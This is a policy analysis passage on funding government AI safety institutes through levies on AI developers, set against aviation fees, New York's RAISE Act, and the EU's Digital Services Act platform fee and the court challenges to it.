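Failures are more visible in aviation than in medicine. Doctors may take years to notice that a drug has harmed thousands of patients who were already ill. A plane crash makes the news within hours, and investigators look for its cause. An aviation regulator therefore has more reason to fear a bad approval than a drug regulator does. That fear is an incomplete safeguard, because a crash can come long after any reward for finishing the approval on time. The first 737 MAX crash came about 19 months after the FAA approved the aircraft.

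The findings on the benefits of speed apply least to aviation. A new drug can save patients who have no other treatment, which is why Philipson's team found such large gains. When a new airliner is late, airlines usually keep flying older ones that are already very safe. The delay wastes money and fuel but causes few deaths, so an aviation authority has less to gain from accepting extra risk to decide faster. Safety modifications are an exception, because delaying them leaves known faults in service.

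Researchers could repeat some of the drug studies on smaller aviation projects, such as changes and repairs. If EASA published the dates on which it received and approved each application, researchers could check whether approvals rise in December or when the queue is long. They could then count how often EASA later had to order a fix, which is roughly the aviation equivalent of a new warning on a drug label.

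## Proposals to fund AI institutes through a levy on developers

Taxpayers fund the main government AI institutes, but some lawmakers want developers to pay through a levy. New York will introduce one in January 2027 to fund a small state office. The EU already collects a similar fee from large online platforms, many of which have challenged it in court.

### Current budgets

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In October 2025, DSIT (2025) planned to give it £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four. DSIT expected this to maintain the institute's current operations, but a flat budget buys less each year as pay and prices rise. DSIT also warned that it might move money between programmes.

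The government changed the plan within a year. In October 2026 it announced another £120 million for the institute, twice its annual budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no period for spending the money. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

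The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department. The administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for fiscal year 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The British institute's £60 million is about $80 million, more than seven times CAISI's $11.0 million, at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million).

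Congress has been cautious about CAISI. For 2026 it told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research but set only a maximum, $10 million, for expanding that work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*. The 2027 request would expand CAISI while cutting NIST's total budget by 28 percent, excluding projects that members of Congress chose. A stopgap has funded the federal government since October, and stopgaps usually hold programmes near the previous year's level.

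The EU budget pays for the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and oversees developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act did not include a supervisory fee like the one the EU charges online platforms.

Industry contributes voluntarily to some government AI work. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and the government is investing £100 million. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats and is separate from the institute that tests the companies' models. A gift that large to the institute would give it a stronger reason to please the companies than a levy would, because companies can stop donating, whereas a levy is compulsory.

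### Work without an application

An AI institute tests models, studies risks and helps to develop technical standards. Unlike aircraft certification, most of this work leads to no certificate, and a developer can usually release a model without the institute's approval. Like continuing airworthiness, the work often has no applicant to charge.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that the British institute is not guaranteed access to new models before their release, because it is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. An earlier Commons committee had a similar concern in 2024, amid suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to some developers' models, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman*.

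A developer that dislikes the institute's findings can decline to share its next model, which gives it a kind of leverage that Airbus does not have over EASA. A levy would not change that. The 2026 report lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to obtain access to models, but it does not list a shortage of money.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals in the US Congress: the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the regulator could charge an application fee much as EASA does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies,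 so a recurring surveillance fee would suit it better. None of the three was law in early December 2026.

### Levy laws and proposals

New York's levy comes from the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

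The act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. "Large frontier developers" will pay the office's running costs, including indirect costs, "in pro rata shares". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and whose revenue, counting affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. The act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

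The act does not define a pro rata share. The department could divide the cost equally, by revenue, or by the number of models each company operates. Hypothetically, if the office cost $10 million a year and five companies had to pay, a company with half of their combined revenue would owe $2 million under an equal split and $5 million under a split by revenue. The act also sets no cap on the total, but requires the money to go towards administering the law.

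A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. After a hearing, the office can charge a company that pays late an additional amount equal to what it owes. It can also fine a company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, for failing to file a statement or correct false information. A company with more than $500 million in revenue has far more to lose from the ban on operating than from that fine.

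The office will have less to do than an AI institute. It will receive reports of serious safety incidents, usually within 72 hours, and review developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2028 it will publish a yearly report. The act does not require it to test models. New York will therefore provide evidence on how developers react to a levy, but little on whether a levy can fund a large technical staff.

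Early drafts of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, took an approach closer to an application fee. They would have created a Frontier Model Division that could charge developers fees, including one for submitting a safety certification, to cover its reasonable costs. Amendments in August 2024 removed the division, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month.

In 2024, Britain's Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to consider a "one-off or recurring industry levy" for regulators' work on AI, Tech Monitor reported. The committee thought the £10 million the government had given regulators was too little. It suggested that a levy to help bodies such as Ofcom, the communications regulator, could either supplement public funding or replace it. Replacing public funding would be riskier, because a dispute over the levy could then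 threaten a regulator's whole AI budget.

The table compares these plans with the EU's platform fee.

| Law or proposal | Who pays | How the bill is divided | Who sets the amount | Cap | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Pro rata shares, not defined in the act | Department of Financial Services | None beyond the cost of administering the law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
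| Early drafts of SB 1047 | Developers, including those submitting certifications | Fees to cover costs | Frontier Model Division | Reasonable costs | Fees dropped and bill vetoed in 2024 |
| Commons committee's 2024 levy | AI industry | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | A recommendation to consider |
| EU platform fee | Very large online platforms and search engines | By number of users in the EU | European Commission | 0.05 percent of a company's worldwide net income | In force, with court cases |

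### The EU's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks. The European Commission directly supervises the largest services, those that at least about 10 percent of the EU's population use each month, and charges their owners a yearly fee for this supervision.

The calculation starts with the Commission's estimate of what supervision will cost next year. According to its rules on the fee, collected by the website Eurlexa, the European Commission divides that cost among the designated services, then adjusts each share for the number of users and for how many days of the year the service was on the list. If *C* is the total cost, *u* a service's number of users and *t* its days on the list, its share is roughly

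*C* × *ut* ÷ (the sum of *ut* for all services).

Under the rules that the European Commission (2023) adopted, no company has to pay more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income from the previous year, and a company that made a loss pays nothing. Meta objects that profitable companies therefore pay a disproportionate amount, even when a loss-making service has many users or needs more supervision (The Star, *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*, 2025).

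In an invented example, three services are on the list all year, and supervising them costs €15 million. Services A and B each have 200 million users and C has 100 million, so their shares are €6 million, €6 million and €3 million. If B's owner made a loss, B pays nothing. A and C then split B's €6 million in proportion to their users, which raises A's bill to €10 million and C's to €5 million. A's owner would need a net income of at least €20 billion to owe the full €10 million. If it earned less, the cap would lower A's bill, and the difference would either go uncovered or be added to C's.

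Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission charged platforms €58.2 million in 2024 for the following year's work. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That is almost a fifth of the total, roughly twice the share of EASA's budget that a very large aircraft manufacturer might contribute.

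In 2025 the fee paid for €42.6 million of the €46.1 million the European Commission spent on its work under the act, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The EU budget paid for the rest, including general policy guidance and support for the supervision of smaller services.

The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million of fee money in 2025, so it collected €15.7 million more than it needed. About half of the surplus came from staff costs, because the Commission hired 80 people later in the year than planned. It will account for the surplus when it estimates its costs for 2027, so platforms wait two years for the benefit and the Commission builds no lasting reserve like EASA's.

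In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a very large search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI, an AI developer, can now be charged the fee if it makes a profit. But the fee would pay for supervising ChatGPT as an online service, not for testing the models behind it for dangerous capabilities.

### Court challenges to the fee

Meta and TikTok challenged the first year's fees and won on procedure. To compare platforms, the Commission had estimated their user numbers with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and attached its method to each company's bill. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use one method for all platforms because it had good reason to doubt that they all counted users in the same way.

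The Commission wrongly set out its method for calculating the fee in the bills themselves. The act requires it to do this in a delegated act, a kind of regulation on which it must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, can then object. The Commission argued that it would have to keep updating a detailed regulation as methods of estimating users changed, but the General Court rejected this argument.

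The court annulled the decisions but let the Commission keep the money for the time being. The companies still had to pay, as the Court of Justice of the European Union stressed in its press release, and the judges feared that immediate refunds could leave the Commission unable to supervise the companies. The court gave the Commission up to 12 months after the judgments became final to correct the method.

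The judgments are not yet final. The Commission appealed against the one in Meta's favour on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*, and also appealed against TikTok's. Google, Amazon, Zalando and Stripchat then sued too, and by March 2026 eleven cases were before the courts, six of them about the 2025 fees. Some of the new cases challenge both the counting of users and the use of a whole group's profits to set the cap, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026).

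Yet every company paid by the 31 December deadline, and the Commission received all of the €54.8 million it charged in 2025. The disputes match the prediction that companies facing a levy will fight over the total and the formula. They created legal work for the Commission and made its income less certain, but they did not interrupt its funding.

The Commission also remained willing to act against the platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, more than twice what it collected in fees from all platforms that year. One fine is not enough evidence to tell whether the Commission is more lenient with the platforms that pay the most in fees.

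### What a levy on Anthropic would raise

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). A levy of 0.1 percent would have raised

0.001 × $17 billion = $17 million.

The $17 million from one company in a single quarter is one and a half times CAISI's annual budget. Four such quarters would bring in $68 million, about 85 percent of the British institute's $80 million. A very low rate would therefore fund an institute.

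A year earlier, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, the same levy would have raised only $1.4 million. An institute's work did not grow twelvefold in that time. An institute funded by a fixed percentage of revenue could quickly collect far more than it needed, and it would lose income in a downturn. It makes more sense for a legislature to fix the total and divide it among the companies, as the EU does.

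Profit would be a worse base than revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter and a much larger net loss, mostly because of an accounting charge. If it made a loss for the whole year, it would pay nothing under the EU's cap. To collect $80 million under that cap, the payers would need a combined net income of at least

$80 million ÷ 0.0005 = $160 billion.

Profitable companies such as Google would end up paying to test the models of unprofitable rivals.

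Suppose an institute costs $80 million a year and four developers share the cost in proportion to their revenue. Developer A has annual revenue of $68 billion, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue times four. The other figures are invented. The four developers' combined revenue is $160 billion, so the levy rate is 0.05 percent.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Levy | Share of the total | Levy if A leaves and the total stays at $80 million |
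|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $68 billion | $34 million | 42.5% | – |
| B | $60 billion | $30 million | 37.5% | $52.2 million |
| C | $22 billion | $11 million | 13.75% | $19.1 million |
| D | $10 billion | $5 million | 6.25% | $8.7 million |

A and B supply 80 percent of the money. If A leaves and the rate stays at 0.05 percent, the institute's income falls to $46 million, a much worse loss than EASA suffered in the pandemic. If the legislature keeps the total at $80 million, the remaining companies' bills rise by 74 percent, giving them a good reason to complain or leave too.

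A payment dispute would be easier for the institute to manage than a company's departure. If A refuses to pay for a year while it argues in court, the institute needs a reserve of $34 million, or about five months' spending. For 2026, EASA budgeted a reserve of about two and a half months of fees. The institute could hold a smaller reserve if companies had to pay while they contested the levy, as EASA's appeals and the platform fee require in practice.

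The legislature could also limit how much any company pays. If no developer may supply more than a quarter of the budget, A and B pay $20 million each, while C and D still pay $11 million and $5 million. Taxpayers would cover the remaining $24 million, or 30 percent of the budget. Without public money, that cost would fall on C and D, the smaller payers.

### Designing a levy

If legislators decide to charge developers, aviation offers some guidance, though an AI levy would have fewer payers and a faster-changing industry.

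A levy is a better fit than an application fee as long as developers do not need approval to release a model. Developers who paid an institute for each voluntary test could stop requesting tests when they disliked the results. If the law required approval, they would not have that choice, and an application fee could then fund part of the institute's work, provided developers owed the fee whether or not the model was approved.

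A levy must define carefully who pays. New York's computing threshold is easy to state, but a developer that learns to train strong models with less computing could fall below it and stop paying, even though its models might be as dangerous as before. A definition based on revenue is harder to escape, but a company that sells many products will dispute how much of its revenue comes from AI.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could still charge them according to their sales or users in the country, much as the EU counts each platform's European users. If a small country set the levy too high, a developer might keep its newest models out of that market, but a levy of 0.05 percent is unlikely to have that effect.

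Somebody outside the institute should set the rates, as the European Commission does for EASA. In New York, the department that runs the new office also sets the rates, which leaves companies more room to bargain with their supervisors. The Commission likewise both sets and spends the EU's platform fee. A legislature could avoid some of the court cases the EU has faced by writing the formula and data sources into law before charging any company, though this would make it harder to adopt better data later.

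An institute also needs the freedom to hire. EASA has a cap on its posts regardless of its income, and the Commission collected platform fees in 2024 for staff it recruited later in 2025 than planned. A permanent fee does not guarantee permanent jobs either, since 92 of the 138 full-time-equivalent staff funded by the platform fee in 2025 were contract agents. AI institutes compete with rich companies for specialists, so the authority to offer good salaries and lasting jobs may matter more to them than another source of income.

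Public money should continue alongside a levy. It would cover work that no payer should control, such as research on risks from the whole industry, and keep the institute running during a dispute. A useful model is American drug law, under which fees may add to what Congress provides but may not replace it. A legislature could set a minimum public share, although a later legislature could repeal it. The OECD has found that regulators with mixed funding often report shortages, which suggests that each payer may wait for the other to contribute.

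Finally, no company should get a faster review by paying more, and the institute should not lose money by taking longer. Like American drug companies, AI developers would have a strong reason to ask for review deadlines, because they release models often and compete to be first. An institute that accepted deadlines might report on a model before finishing the most difficult tests.

### The case for appropriations

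Governments can afford to fund AI institutes without a levy. CAISI's $11.0 million would fund the FAA's safety organisation for about two days, and Britain allocated another £120 million in a single budget. A levy would require a formula, a list of payers, a collection system and lawyers to defend it. For a body of CAISI's size, those costs could take a noticeable part of the money raised.

Much of an institute's work also benefits people other than the companies that would pay. CAISI plans to use its extra money partly to study advanced Chinese models. The developers of those models might owe nothing under an American levy, especially if they release the models for anyone to download and earn little from them in the United States. American companies would then pay for research on their competitors. Governments usually fund national security from general taxes because it benefits the public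 as a whole.

Public funding may also help an institute keep developers' cooperation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* argues that the British institute should be an independent technical body and not become a regulator. A company might share a model more readily with researchers who cannot charge it fees. But this argument is weaker if governments give institutes the legal power to demand access, because the institutes would then depend less on companies' goodwill.

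Taxpayer funding also makes an institute's results easier for the public to judge. If an institute funded by Anthropic and OpenAI declared their models safe, critics would question its independence even if the tests were excellent. No aviation study has shown that fees bias technical findings, but an institute that publishes advice and has no power to enforce it depends heavily on its reputation. Parliament or Congress can ask a taxpayer-funded institute how it spent its money and whether it gave any developer special treatment.

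Appropriations also create a form of dependence. According to the 2027 request, CAISI's larger budget would support testing, but it would also "accelerate AI innovation" and promote American technology abroad. A centre that has to help an industry win customers may be reluctant to publish unfavourable findings about that industry's products. A levy would not remove this conflict while the centre remained in the Commerce Department with the same duties, and could make it worse if companies used their payments to argue for a larger say in its work.

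Public money is also less secure than a levy. A government shutdown could interrupt CAISI's testing while developers kept releasing models, as a past shutdown interrupted new aircraft certification. A new government could shrink an institute for reasons unrelated to its work. Britain's plan to 2029/30 gives its institute more certainty than a yearly budget gives an American agency, but DSIT can change the figures. Legislators could reduce these risks without a levy by voting money for several years and letting an institute carry some of it forward.

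Governments could also tax AI companies, put the revenue into the general budget, and let the legislature decide how much to give the institute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on AI companies' revenue, on tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), on data centres and on chips. Developers would contribute to the cost of oversight, and disputes over their tax bills would not involve the institute that tests their models. The institute would still have to persuade legislators to fund it every year, in competition with everything else that tax revenue pays for.
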